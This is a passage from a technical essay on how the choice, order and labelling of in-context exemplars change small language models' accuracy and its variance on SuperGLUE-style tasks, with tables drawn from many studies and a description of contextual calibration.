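| Training set | CB accuracy | CB F1 | RTE accuracy | MultiRC exact match |
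|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 83.9% | 76.2 | 66.4% | 38.9% |
| Second | 82.1% | 57.4 | 61.4% | 39.2% |
| Third | 87.5% | 84.0 | 61.4% | 34.7% |

The standard deviation of accuracy is 2.7 points on CB and 2.9 on RTE. On CB, the three models got 47, 46 and 49 of the 56 questions right. The first two differ by one question in accuracy but by 19 points in F1, which gives heavy weight to the rare neutral cases. These differences reflect the randomness of training as well as the choice of examples, and they don't directly measure the effect of changing exemplars in a prompt.

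Schick and Schütze suspected that GPT-3 is less sensitive to the choice of examples because it gains much less from them than a fine-tuned model does from the same number. They noted that GPT-3 did only slightly better with 32 exemplars than with one on most subtasks. But accuracy can vary widely between draws even when the average gain is small. The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 44.6% on CB without exemplars and averaged 43.5% with four, but its four-exemplar accuracy varied by 11.9 points between draws.

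GPT-3 drew new exemplars for each question, which better explains the remark, and the 2021 measurements show how much variation this could have hidden. The 175-billion-parameter model averaged 58.7% on RTE. At that mean, repeated tests on 277 questions with fresh draws would have a standard deviation of at most 3.0 points. The measured spread with one set of exemplars for all questions was 11.9 points. On CB, the figures are at most 6.6 and 19.4 points.

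However, GPT-3's published SuperGLUE scores use 32 exemplars, and the measurements on CB and RTE stop at eight, so the remark may still hold for fixed sets of 32.

More recent SuperGLUE figures over several seeds also come from fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports standard deviations in accuracy over five seeds of 0.5 points on BoolQ, 1.0 on CB, 1.7 on WiC, 3.5 on MultiRC, 3.6 on COPA and 4.3 on RTE.

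The paper also reports how often two runs give the same answer, which most studies of exemplars leave out. On COPA, mean accuracy was 73.2%, but two runs agreed on only 67.6% of the questions. Each COPA question has two possible answers, so two runs disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. Half the disagreement rate, 0.162, therefore estimates $A + I$, here for training runs instead of exemplar sets. If all of it were interaction, accuracy on the 100 validation questions would have a spread of 4.0 points. The measured spread was 3.6, so the five models may have been equally good overall, even though two runs disagreed on about a third of the questions. A tester can make the same calculation for exemplar sets from the saved answers, without calling the model again.

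### Different exemplars and different orders

A new random seed usually changes both the exemplars and their order. To separate the two effects, a tester has to reorder the same exemplars, or replace them while keeping the arrangement fixed.

*Calibrate Before Use* tested how the choice and order of exemplars affect accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels as positive or negative. The researchers drew ten sets of four exemplars and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with all 24 orders of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In another test, the model scored 88.5% with a negative exemplar followed by a positive one, and 51.3% with the order reversed.

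These figures are extremes, and the typical variation is smaller. If 24 accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst differ by about 3.9 standard deviations, so a range of 39 points implies a standard deviation of about 10 points. The same model had a similar standard deviation, 10.2 points, on SST-2 across five random draws that changed both the exemplars and their order.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison systematically on newer models. They drew ten sets of exemplars for each task, sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, and applied the same ten shuffles to every set. This gave 100 accuracies per model and task, all on the same 500 questions. The prompts had between 8 and 28 exemplars. The tasks covered news and encyclopedia topics, multiple-choice exam questions and school mathematics, and none came from SuperGLUE.

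The effect of the exemplars, measured as the standard deviation over the ten sets under one shuffle and averaged over the shuffles, was 2.25 points. The effect of their order, measured as the standard deviation over the ten shuffles of one set and averaged over the sets, was 1.97 points. Both averages include one model with 27 billion parameters and the commercial GPT-5 Nano, but the 13 smaller models alone give the same two figures to within a tenth of a point.

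| Model family | Parameters | Spread over exemplars | Spread over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 2.45, 1.46, 1.66, 1.55 | 2.23, 1.34, 1.29, 1.19 |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | 2.79, 1.70 | 2.17, 1.61 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 2.09, 1.45 | 2.04, 1.15 |
| Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 2.00, 1.72, 3.93 | 1.84, 1.52, 2.77 |
| DeepSeek distilled | 1.5B, 7B | 3.64, 2.81 | 3.62, 2.87 |

Changing the seed changes both factors at once, so neither column alone gives the spread a tester would see. The combined variance is at least the larger of the two variances and at most their sum, so the seed spread in an average case lies between about 2.3 and 3.0 points. On a 500-question test with an interaction variance of 0.05, the accuracies would differ by 1.0 point even if all the prompts were equally good, so much of the 1.2-point order effect for the largest Qwen model may be interaction.

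Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, used a different method to separate the effects of exemplar choice and exemplar order. They changed one factor ten times while holding everything else fixed, and took the standard deviation of the scores. They repeated this with 20 different settings of everything else and averaged the 20 standard deviations to get that factor's contribution. They gave each model two exemplars per label, had it generate a short answer without random sampling, and scored 1,000 test questions by F1 averaged over the labels. The table shows the contribution of exemplar choice, then that of order.

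| Task (number of labels) | Flan-T5 base | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (2) | 2.1 / 0.9 | 12.1 / 8.6 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| CoLA, grammaticality (2) | 3.1 / 1.8 | 8.9 / 3.0 | 9.1 / 3.6 |
| MRPC, paraphrase (2) | 0.3 / 0.2 | 2.5 / 2.3 | 6.3 / 8.0 |
| AG News, topic (4) | 0.8 / 0.7 | 6.1 / 3.9 | 1.9 / 0.9 |
| TREC, question type (6) | 0.8 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 5.6 | 3.3 / 1.9 |
| SNIPS, user intent (7) | 1.6 / 1.8 | 5.7 / 5.6 | 3.3 / 3.0 |

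Many of these spreads are several times larger than Li and colleagues' averages. The two 7-billion-parameter models also differ sharply on SST-2, where Zephyr had a tiny spread and a mean F1 of only 60, while Mistral had a spread of 12.1 points and a mean of 67. Pecher and colleagues noticed that both models often wrote longer answers on this task, and they marked an answer wrong if it matched more than one label, so some of the difference between the models may come from how they worded their answers.

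The experiment also shows how easy it is to attribute variation from other sources to order. When the researchers changed everything at once, as a new seed does, the scores of Flan-T5 on SST-2 varied by 2.1 points in the runs meant to study order. With everything else fixed to a single setting, order seemed to contribute 3.0 points, but its average contribution over the 20 settings was 0.9. Shuffling only one set of exemplars measures how sensitive that set is to order, which may be far from typical.

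Li and colleagues conclude that the order of exemplars matters about as much as the choice of exemplars, while Pecher and colleagues conclude that models are not consistently sensitive to order. Their measurements are more similar, however, because in both studies choice has a somewhat larger effect than order on average, by 14% in Li and colleagues' data and by about a third for Mistral and Zephyr in Pecher and colleagues' data.

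Much of the disagreement comes from the threshold. Pecher and colleagues call a factor important only if it contributes more than all the other factors combined, including the choice of exemplars. By that standard, exemplar order is unimportant for Mistral on SST-2, because it contributes 8.6 points and the other factors together contribute 10.7. The threshold is useful for deciding which factor to control first, but 8.6 points is a large contribution to an error bar regardless of the other factors.

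### Newer models on entailment tasks

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones* (2026) reports the measurements closest to RTE and CB for current small models. The researchers tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to 8 bits per weight, and used label-likelihood scoring. Their tasks included MNLI, which has the same three labels as CB; QNLI, which tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question; and SciTail, which tests whether a sentence supports a statement from school science.

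The researchers drew ten sets of up to 15 exemplars, matching the label mix of the dataset, and used each set on all questions. They took the exemplars from the evaluation data and removed all 150 of them before testing.

The paper gives 95% intervals for the mean over the ten draws. Each interval's half-width is $2.26/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.715, times the seed spread, so multiplying the half-width by 1.4 gives the spread. Each cell shows the mean accuracy, the spread and the shot count.

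| Model | QNLI | MNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 73.7 ± 2.7 ($k=8$) | 50.4 ± 4.3 ($k=1$) | 61.4 ± 5.7 ($k=15$) |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 82.0 ± 1.0 ($k=10$) | 80.7 ± 0.7 ($k=15$) | 74.6 ± 3.6 ($k=5$) |
| Mistral, 7B | 84.1 ± 1.1 ($k=3$) | 72.2 ± 1.7 ($k=10$) | 72.8 ± 3.5 ($k=2$) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 82.3 ± 1.4 ($k=1$) | 68.9 ± 2.0 ($k=1$) | 87.1 ± 1.3 ($k=1$) |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 89.6 ± 0.2 ($k=15$) | 80.9 ± 0.7 ($k=15$) | 86.4 ± 1.4 ($k=10$) |

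These spreads are small by the standards of 2021, but they come from each model's best setting. The researchers tried several shot counts and kept the one with the highest F1 on the same questions. On MNLI, Phi-4-mini predicted only one label when given one exemplar and still did badly with five. With eight, its accuracy varied widely between draws, and with 15 it reached 80.7% with a spread of 0.7. A user with only eight labelled cases would therefore have found the model much less stable than the table suggests. The single-exemplar settings also always use an exemplar labelled entailment, so they leave out any variation from drawing a different label.

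MNLI and QNLI have thousands of validation questions, so the interaction between exemplars and questions averages out, and the spread across seeds is almost entirely exemplar variance. If Gemma 2 had the same exemplar standard deviation of 0.7 points on CB, and an interaction variance of 0.05, its standard deviation across seeds on CB's 56 questions would be 3.1 points.

Schoch and Ji (2025) included RTE among the eight tasks in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*. They tested eight models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 256 questions per task, using the default prompts of a widely used evaluation program. For each task they drew five sets of 20 exemplars and put each set in 20 random orders. They then added the exemplars to the prompt one by one and measured accuracy after each addition.

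Averaged over all runs, most of the improvement came within the first eight exemplars, in line with earlier advice on how many to use. In individual runs, however, accuracy kept jumping up and down as far as the twentieth exemplar, so almost no single user would see the smooth average curve. For nearly every model and task, a single exemplar could raise accuracy well above the zero-shot score or push it well below, depending on the exemplar.

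The shaded bands in Schoch and Ji's plots show the standard deviation over the five sets, after averaging each set over its 20 orders. This averaging makes the bands much narrower than the spread of single prompts. If a set's accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across orders, the mean of 20 orders has a standard deviation of only 1.1. The bands are a fair guide to the uncertainty of the average curve, but they understate how much accuracy varies between single prompts.

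### Model size, shot count and subtask

The five studies of prompting differ in almost every part of the design, which limits how far one can line up their numbers.

| Study | Models | $k$ | Draws | Questions | Answer and metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Calibrate Before Use* | GPT-2 1.5B; GPT-3 2.7B and 175B | 1, 4, 8 | 5 | probably 56 (CB) and 277 (RTE) | label likelihood, accuracy |
| Pecher and colleagues | Flan-T5 base, two of 7B, one of 13B | 2 per label | 10 for each of 20 settings | 1,000 | short generated answer, F1 |
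| Schoch and Ji | 8 models, 160M to 13B | 1 to 20 | 5 sets in 20 orders | 256 | program defaults, accuracy |
| Li and colleagues | 13 small models, one of 27B, GPT-5 Nano | 8 to 28 | 10 sets in 10 orders | 500 | accuracy |
| *How Many Examples, and Which Ones* | 5 models, 3B to 9B | 1 to 15 | 10 | full split less 150 | label likelihood, accuracy |

Within a model family, the accuracy of larger models usually varies less when the exemplars change. In Li and colleagues' data, the spread over exemplars falls from the smallest to the largest member of the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Gemma 2 and distilled DeepSeek families. On the entailment tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Llama had the largest spread in all three columns, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma had the smallest in two.

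Larger models sometimes vary more than smaller ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a bigger spread than the versions with 1 and 3 billion, mostly because of two tasks. On DBpedia, which asks for the topic of an encyclopedia article, its spread was 13.2 points and its mean accuracy only 33%, while the 3-billion version averaged 78%. On its five steadier tasks, the 8-billion version had an average spread of 1.6 points, about the same as the 3-billion version. Pecher and colleagues found Flan-T5 base, the smallest of their models, steadier than the 7-billion models on most tasks. In 2021, the 175-billion GPT-3 varied far more on RTE than the 2.7-billion version, which was at chance. How reliably a model does the task seems to predict its spread better than its size does.

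Using more exemplars tends to reduce the effect of which ones are drawn, though the evidence is thin. On CB, the spread was smaller with eight exemplars than with one for both small models from 2021, but five draws are too few to distinguish the drops from chance. Pecher and colleagues offer firmer support. They score each factor by taking the spread it causes, subtracting the spread due to all other factors, and dividing by the total spread. For Zephyr on SST-2, the score for exemplar choice fell from 0.39 with two exemplars per label to 0.02 with ten. It also fell for every other model and dataset they tested, but the effect of exemplar order didn't change consistently.

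Schoch and Ji observed that single runs stay erratic up to 20 exemplars. A longer prompt includes more of the variety in the training data, but its exemplars still appear in only one order. Results also don't always become more stable with each added exemplar. Phi-4-mini, for example, goes through an unstable stage at eight.

CB has larger spreads than RTE for the small models. It has fewer questions and an uneven mix of labels, and both widen the spread even if the model processes the passages in the same way. SciTail, where 63% of the cases are neutral, also had the widest spreads of the three newer entailment tasks. Pecher and colleagues found that exemplar order mattered more on tasks with many labels than on tasks with two, which would make it a smaller concern for most of SuperGLUE. That may not hold, given the 39-point swing on SST-2, which has two labels.

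None of the five studies tested BoolQ, COPA, MultiRC, ReCoRD, WiC or WSC. For subtasks with one mark per question, however, the number of questions, $n$, limits the seed spread that interaction alone can produce. The limit is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which gives 5.0 points on COPA, 4.9 on WSC, 2.0 on WiC and 0.9 on BoolQ. A 3-point spread on BoolQ, measured over enough draws, would therefore mean that some exemplar sets are better than others, while the same spread on COPA could arise from equally good sets.

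## Why exemplars change the answers: label balance, order and label words

Changing the exemplars can make a model more likely to answer "True" regardless of the question. It can also change how well the model distinguishes questions whose answer is True from the rest. Bias toward one label explains much of the instability of small models on tasks with a fixed list of answers, and a tester can partly remove it without more labelled data.

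### The same shift on every question

Suppose that a subtask has two labels and the tester uses label-likelihood scoring. The answer to question $i$ then depends on its log-odds,

$$\ell_i = \ln\frac{P_i(\text{True})}{P_i(\text{False})},$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives each label word after the whole prompt. The model answers True if $\ell_i$ is positive and False if it is negative. The simplest thing a new exemplar set can do is add the same number to every log-odds. In this invented example, the second set adds 1.5.

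| Question | Correct answer | Log-odds, first set | Answer | Log-odds, second set | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 2.1 | True | 3.6 | True |
| 2 | True | 1.6 | True | 3.1 | True |
| 3 | True | 1.2 | True | 2.7 | True |
| 4 | True | 0.7 | True | 2.2 | True |
| 5 | True | −0.3 | False (wrong) | 1.2 | True |
| 6 | False | 0.4 | True (wrong) | 1.9 | True (wrong) |
| 7 | False | −0.5 | False | 1.0 | True (wrong) |
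| 8 | False | −0.9 | False | 0.6 | True (wrong) |
| 9 | False | −1.4 | False | 0.1 | True (wrong) |
| 10 | False | −2.2 | False | −0.7 | False |

Four answers flip from False to True. The answer to question 5 becomes right and the answers to questions 7, 8 and 9 become wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The ranking of the questions does not change. In 24 of the 25 possible pairs of a question whose correct answer is True and one whose correct answer is False, the True question has the higher log-odds under either set. If the tester answered True only when the log-odds were above 1.5 instead of above 0, the second set would score 80% again. A third set that subtracted 1.5 from the original values would score 70%, so three sets that separate the questions equally well can differ in accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

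A shift toward answering True helps on questions whose answer is True and hurts on the others, so some of its effect appears as interaction variance. These gains and losses partly cancel in the total score when a subtask's labels are balanced, but cancel less when one label dominates, as on CB.

*Calibrate Before Use* tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on SST-2, a film-review task. With one particular prompt, the model gave a high probability of "Positive" to many negative reviews, so the usual 50% cutoff misclassified them. A cutoff of 68% (log-odds of 0.75 instead of 0) would have classified 94% of the validation reviews correctly. The researchers needed the correct answers to find this cutoff, so a tester with only a few labelled cases could not have set it that way.

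### Three biases toward particular labels

*Calibrate Before Use* traces such shifts to three tendencies of the model.

**Majority-label bias** is a model's tendency to give the answers that occur most often in the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-3 four SST-2 exemplars with different mixes and orders of labels, and counted how often it answered "Positive" on a balanced validation set. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the model gave that label much more often. A single exemplar is an extreme case, because its label is the only one in the prompt. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% without exemplars to 25.9% with one, and the researchers attribute such drops to the model repeating the exemplar's label. The bias also affects open-ended answers. On a fact-completion task, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four exemplar answers, although only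 24.7% of the correct answers did.

**Recency bias** is the tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt. With two positive exemplars followed by two negative ones, the model strongly favoured "Negative". Nearly 90% of its answers were still "Negative" when three positive exemplars came before a single negative one. On the fact task, the model repeated the answers of the first and second exemplars about 8 points too often, the third exemplar's answer 14 points too often, and the fourth's 16 points too often.

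**Common-token bias** is a model's tendency to choose words that are frequent in its training text. On DBpedia, where all topics are equally common, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The correlation between how common a topic's name is on the web and how often the model chose it was 0.67. This measurement used no exemplars, so the bias comes from the model and the label words. If the label words stay the same, the bias does not by itself make results differ between draws of exemplars. But it affects how close the model is to giving the same answer to every question, and so how many answers a further shift will flip.

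Changing only the answer labels can change scores substantially. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and labelled the four options A to D, 1 to 4, or I to IV. Without exemplars, mean accuracy was 42.2% with letters, 63.1% with ordinary numbers and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Adding three exemplars made no significant difference on average. Much of this gap probably comes from invalid answers rather than a preference among the allowed ones, since the models generated text and Lim and Lim accepted only the exact symbol. When they deleted the text of the options, so that a model could only guess, accuracy was 23.3% with ordinary numbers, close to the expected 25%, but only 13.9% with letters. This suggests that many answers were not one of the four letters. Label-likelihood scoring rules out such answers.

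### Contextual calibration

If a prompt shifts every question by the same amount, a question with no content should show the size of the shift. *Calibrate Before Use* turns this idea into a correction called contextual calibration:

1. Build the usual prompt, but put an empty input such as "N/A" in place of the question.
2. Record the probability of each allowed label and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. Call the result $\hat p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ for label $y$.
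3. For each real question, compute the rescaled label probabilities $\hat p_i(y)$ in the same way.
4. Divide each $\hat p_i(y)$ by $\hat p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ and answer with the label that has the largest ratio.

The researchers averaged the probabilities in step 2 over the inputs "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string. "Calibration" here does not have its usual statistical meaning, which is that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

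With two labels, dividing by the empty input's probabilities is the same as subtracting its log-odds:

$$\ell_i^{\text{cal}} = \ell_i - \ell_{\text{cf}}.$$

For example, after one negative and one positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, so calibration moves the cutoff for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In the invented example, calibration would restore the 80% score if the empty input had log-odds of 1.5 under the second set. With log-odds of 3, it would subtract too much and the score would be 70%. The method therefore depends on whether the model's bias is about the same on an empty input as on a typical question.

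The next table gives accuracy on CB and RTE after calibration, with the spread over five draws and, in brackets, the change in the mean from the uncalibrated score.

| Subtask | Model | No exemplars | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | GPT-2, 1.5B | 17.9 (−26.7) | 47.1 ± 12.2 (−2.5) | 55.4 ± 7.3 (+15.4) | 63.2 ± 1.4 (+14.3) |
| CB | GPT-3, 2.7B | 50.0 (+5.4) | 33.0 ± 7.3 (−0.8) | 54.2 ± 4.7 (+10.7) | 53.0 ± 7.7 (+9.1) |
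| CB | GPT-3, 175B | 48.2 (+17.8) | 51.8 ± 7.2 (+0.9) | 60.7 ± 6.7 (+15.5) | 65.0 ± 7.9 (+5.4) |
| RTE | GPT-2, 1.5B | 48.5 (−2.5) | 56.3 ± 2.4 (−1.3) | 57.5 ± 1.8 (+4.3) | 57.7 ± 1.3 (+2.8) |
| RTE | GPT-3, 2.7B | 49.5 (+4.7) | 50.4 ± 2.7 (+0.8) | 54.5 ± 4.7 (+10.5) | 54.8 ± 2.8 (+5.6) |
| RTE | GPT-3, 175B | 57.8 (0.0) | 62.8 ± 2.3 (−0.1) | 60.4 ± 8.1 (+1.7) | 65.5 ± 2.5 (−0.7) |

With four or eight exemplars, calibration raised the mean in 11 of 12 cases. With one exemplar, it barely changed the mean, and four of the six changes were small losses. On CB, the 2.7-billion-parameter model with one exemplar stayed at about 33%, the score expected from random guessing among three labels, but its spread across exemplar draws fell from 16.6 to 7.3 points.

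Calibration failed worst for GPT-2 on CB without exemplars, where it cut the number of right answers from 25 to 10 out of 56. One possible reason is that calibration treats all labels as equally likely for a content-free input, while neutral cases are rare on CB. The choice of content-free input also matters. On SST-2 with one exemplar, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the content-free input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man."

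### Single-label collapse in newer small models

Newer small models can also fall back on a single answer, as Phi-4-mini did on MNLI with one exemplar in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones*. MNLI has three equally common labels, so always giving the same answer scores 33.3% accuracy and an F1 of 16.7. Phi-4-mini had an F1 of 50.8 without exemplars, so adding a correct one made it worse. This did not happen on QNLI, which has two labels, so someone testing only that task would have missed the problem.

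To test whether the label of a single exemplar matters, the researchers also compared ten exemplars of each label for each model and dataset. Four of the five models did significantly better with an entailment exemplar than with some other label on at least one dataset. The fifth, Mistral, showed no significant difference on any of the three datasets. Ten exemplars per label could miss a small effect, but the differences for Mistral were also small.

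The researchers measured the size of the effect with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each label's share of the model's answers and its true share. It is 0 when the shares match, and 0.667 when a model gives the same answer to every question on a balanced three-label task. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on MNLI, the distance was 0.260 without exemplars, 0.278 with an entailment exemplar, 0.320 with a contradiction exemplar and 0.607 with a neutral one. A distance of 0.607 means that the model gave one label to about 94% of the questions.

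The paper suggests that entailment exemplars may carry more useful information, but leaves the reason open. An entailment exemplar might also offset a model's bias against that label. This would fit Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose distance on MNLI fell from 0.141 without exemplars to 0.007 with an entailment exemplar. It doesn't fit Llama 3.2 or Gemma 2, whose MNLI answers were less balanced with any kind of single exemplar than with none.

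### Good orders do not carry over to other models

An exemplar order that is safe for one model may not be safe for another, because models may not share the same recency bias. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran all 24 orders of the same four SST-2 exemplars on different sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. The accuracy rankings of the 24 orders on the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05. With only 24 orders, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.4, but the result rules out close agreement.

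They also compared the six possible orders of two positive and two negative labels, and the best orders again varied across model sizes with no visible pattern. The strength of recency bias, and perhaps its direction, therefore seems to depend on the model. Li and colleagues, using much newer models, also concluded that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often, which again points to a shift in label preference. When Lu and colleagues applied contextual calibration to all two-exemplar prompts on the largest GPT-2, accuracy rose considerably but still varied a lot between prompts. Either calibration with an empty input measured the shift badly, or the prompts also changed how the model ranked the questions.

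A better order also does little for a model that has no skill at the task. Lu and colleagues tested five models with 0.1 to 2.7 billion parameters on tasks including CB and RTE. On RTE, the models' accuracies averaged over orders ranged from 48.6% to 55.0%, while always giving the most common label scored 52.7%. Even the four best orders for each model, chosen by looking at the correct answers, averaged 53.4% to 58.2%. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 rose from 70.8% to 74.7% when its orders were chosen the same way.

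### Do the exemplars' labels have to be correct?

Exemplars show the model what the task is, which words count as answers and how to format them. Researchers disagree about how much the model learns from seeing each input paired with its correct label.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, took exemplars apart to find out. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 datasets, including RTE and COPA, usually with 16 exemplars. Replacing every label with a random one from the allowed list lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Other changes did more damage:

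- Using random English words as labels cost 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly.
- Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most settings.
- Dropping the labels or the inputs altogether left the models about as good as with no exemplars, or worse.

Min and colleagues concluded that exemplars mainly help a model to locate an ability that it already has from training.

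*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) disputes this. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, differed by as much as 80 points between correct labels and entirely wrong ones. Kim and colleagues also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels across 17 datasets. In their own setup, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8.

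Differences between the two experiments explain part of the disagreement. On a two-label task, random labels are still right half the time, so they give no information about the task, while entirely wrong labels consistently indicate the opposite answer and can do more harm. In Min and colleagues' own tests, entirely wrong labels lowered GPT-J's classification score by nearly 10 points. Their most prominent results also used "channel" scoring, which picks the label that makes the text of the question most probable, and Kim and colleagues found that it makes wrong labels matter less. Averaging over datasets hid further differences. Min and colleagues later acknowledged a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and random labels for GPT-J on a set of financial sentences.

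Kim and colleagues also found that wrong labels made little difference mainly on tasks that the models could barely do. A small model that scores 50% on RTE, a SuperGLUE task, with correct labels is already at about chance, so a similar score with wrong labels shows little about how it uses the labels.

Model size matters too. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed a growing share of the labels, with 16 exemplars for each label. The accuracy of small models stayed roughly flat, often above chance even when every label was wrong. One of OpenAI's larger models fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it followed the reversed labels. The paper counts even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as small, because it fell to chance but not clearly below. In a second experiment, they replaced the labels with the meaningless words "Foo" and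 "Bar", so that the models could infer the task only from how inputs and labels were paired. On RTE, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored about as well as random guessing, and the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it.

The claim that small models ignore labels may be too strong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared correct and reversed labels over 100 random exemplar sets on the open LLaMa and Falcon models. Reversing the labels usually made accuracy significantly worse when the model beat chance with correct labels. Wei and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset, so they could not have detected small effects on a single task.

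This dispute matters more for the average benefit of exemplars than for the spread between draws. Every draw from the same template shows the same format, and nearly every draw shows the same label words, so both help all draws about equally. An exception is a draw that leaves out a rare label. If the CB exemplars include no neutral case, for example, none of them shows "Neither" as an answer.

### Correct exemplars that lower accuracy

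Even exemplars with correct labels can make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 SST-2 exemplars and replaced some or all of them with edited versions. Each edit reversed a review's sentiment, for example by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" before a statement of praise, and the researchers changed the label to match. The table shows accuracy on ordinary reviews, averaged over 100 runs.

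| Model | No exemplars | 32 original exemplars | 32 edited exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 92.1 |
| Gemma 4, 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Most of the small models did worse with 32 correct but edited exemplars than with none. The choice of sentences also mattered more, as the spread across runs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 grew from 2.7 to 12.2 points. The models had not simply stopped doing the task, since the same Llama model still scored 95.1% when Qiu and colleagues replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

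Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the exemplars and the questions. After seeing many exemplars that reverse a judgement through negation, a model may apply the same reversal to ordinary reviews. When the researchers edited the test reviews in the same way, the edited exemplars helped most models. They raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 48.0% to 88.7%, but lowered that of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 from 46.1% to 28.8%, so matching exemplars to questions does not always help the smallest models. The edits are also far more systematic than the differences between random draws from a training split, so the size of these losses does not show how much accuracy ordinarily varies between seeds.

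The effect of the edited exemplars' position differed between models. With 24 of the 32 exemplars edited, Llama 2 7B scored 77.5% when the edited ones came last, next to the question, and 81.1% when they came first. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.1% when they came last and 83.4% when they came first, the opposite of what recency bias would predict.

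## Searching for good exemplars instead of drawing them at random

Some exemplar sets give a small model much higher accuracy than others, so researchers have developed ways to search for good sets instead of drawing them at random. The resulting score measures the model together with the search, so it no longer estimates the mean accuracy $\mu$ over random draws. The search also usually needs far more labelled examples than fit in the prompt.

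### Four ways to choose exemplars

In the table, "validation questions" are labelled questions the tester uses to choose a prompt. The name is confusing because testers usually compute the final SuperGLUE score on the validation split.

| Choice of exemplars | Labelled cases a user needs | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, averaged | $k$ | accuracy with a typical prompt |
| One set picked on validation questions | a pool of candidates and the validation questions | accuracy of the model after that search |
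| Exemplars retrieved for each question | a pool, often of thousands of cases | accuracy of the model with that retriever and pool |
| A hand-written set | $k$, plus any cases used to revise the set | accuracy with that one prompt |

Repeating the test with new seeds measures exemplar variance only when the exemplars are drawn at random. For a searched set, the tester has to repeat the whole search. A retriever with a fixed pool finds the same exemplars every time, so its spread across seeds is zero, but that doesn't show how well it would work with another pool. To measure the variance of a hand-written set, the tester would need a second writer.

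### The best of several draws

Trying ten exemplar sets and reporting the best score is a small search. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best of $S$ draws is on average $d_S$ seed spreads above the mean, where $d_S$ is the expected maximum of $S$ standard normal values. The last row assumes a seed spread of 5 points.

| Draws, $S$ | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
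| $d_S$ | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 2.51 |
| Best draw above the mean, in points | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 12.5 |

The best of ten is on average 7.7 points above the mean, but only 1.5 points above it for a model with a seed spread of 1 point. Two models with the same typical accuracy could therefore appear to differ by about 6 points because one is less stable.

Some of this lead may be real, because some sets are better than others. Suppose that the tester picks the best of $S$ sets on $m$ validation questions. As with any seed spread, the scores vary between sets with variance $A + I/m$. Only the share $A/(A + I/m)$ of the winner's lead carries over to new questions:

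$$\text{lead on the validation questions} = d_S\sqrt{A + I/m}, \qquad \text{lead on new questions} = \frac{d_S\,A}{\sqrt{A + I/m}}.$$

For the invented model, with a mean of 70%, $A = 0.0025$ and $I = 0.0575$, the best of ten sets has these leads in percentage points:

| Validation questions, $m$ | Lead on those questions | Lead on new questions |
|---|---|---|
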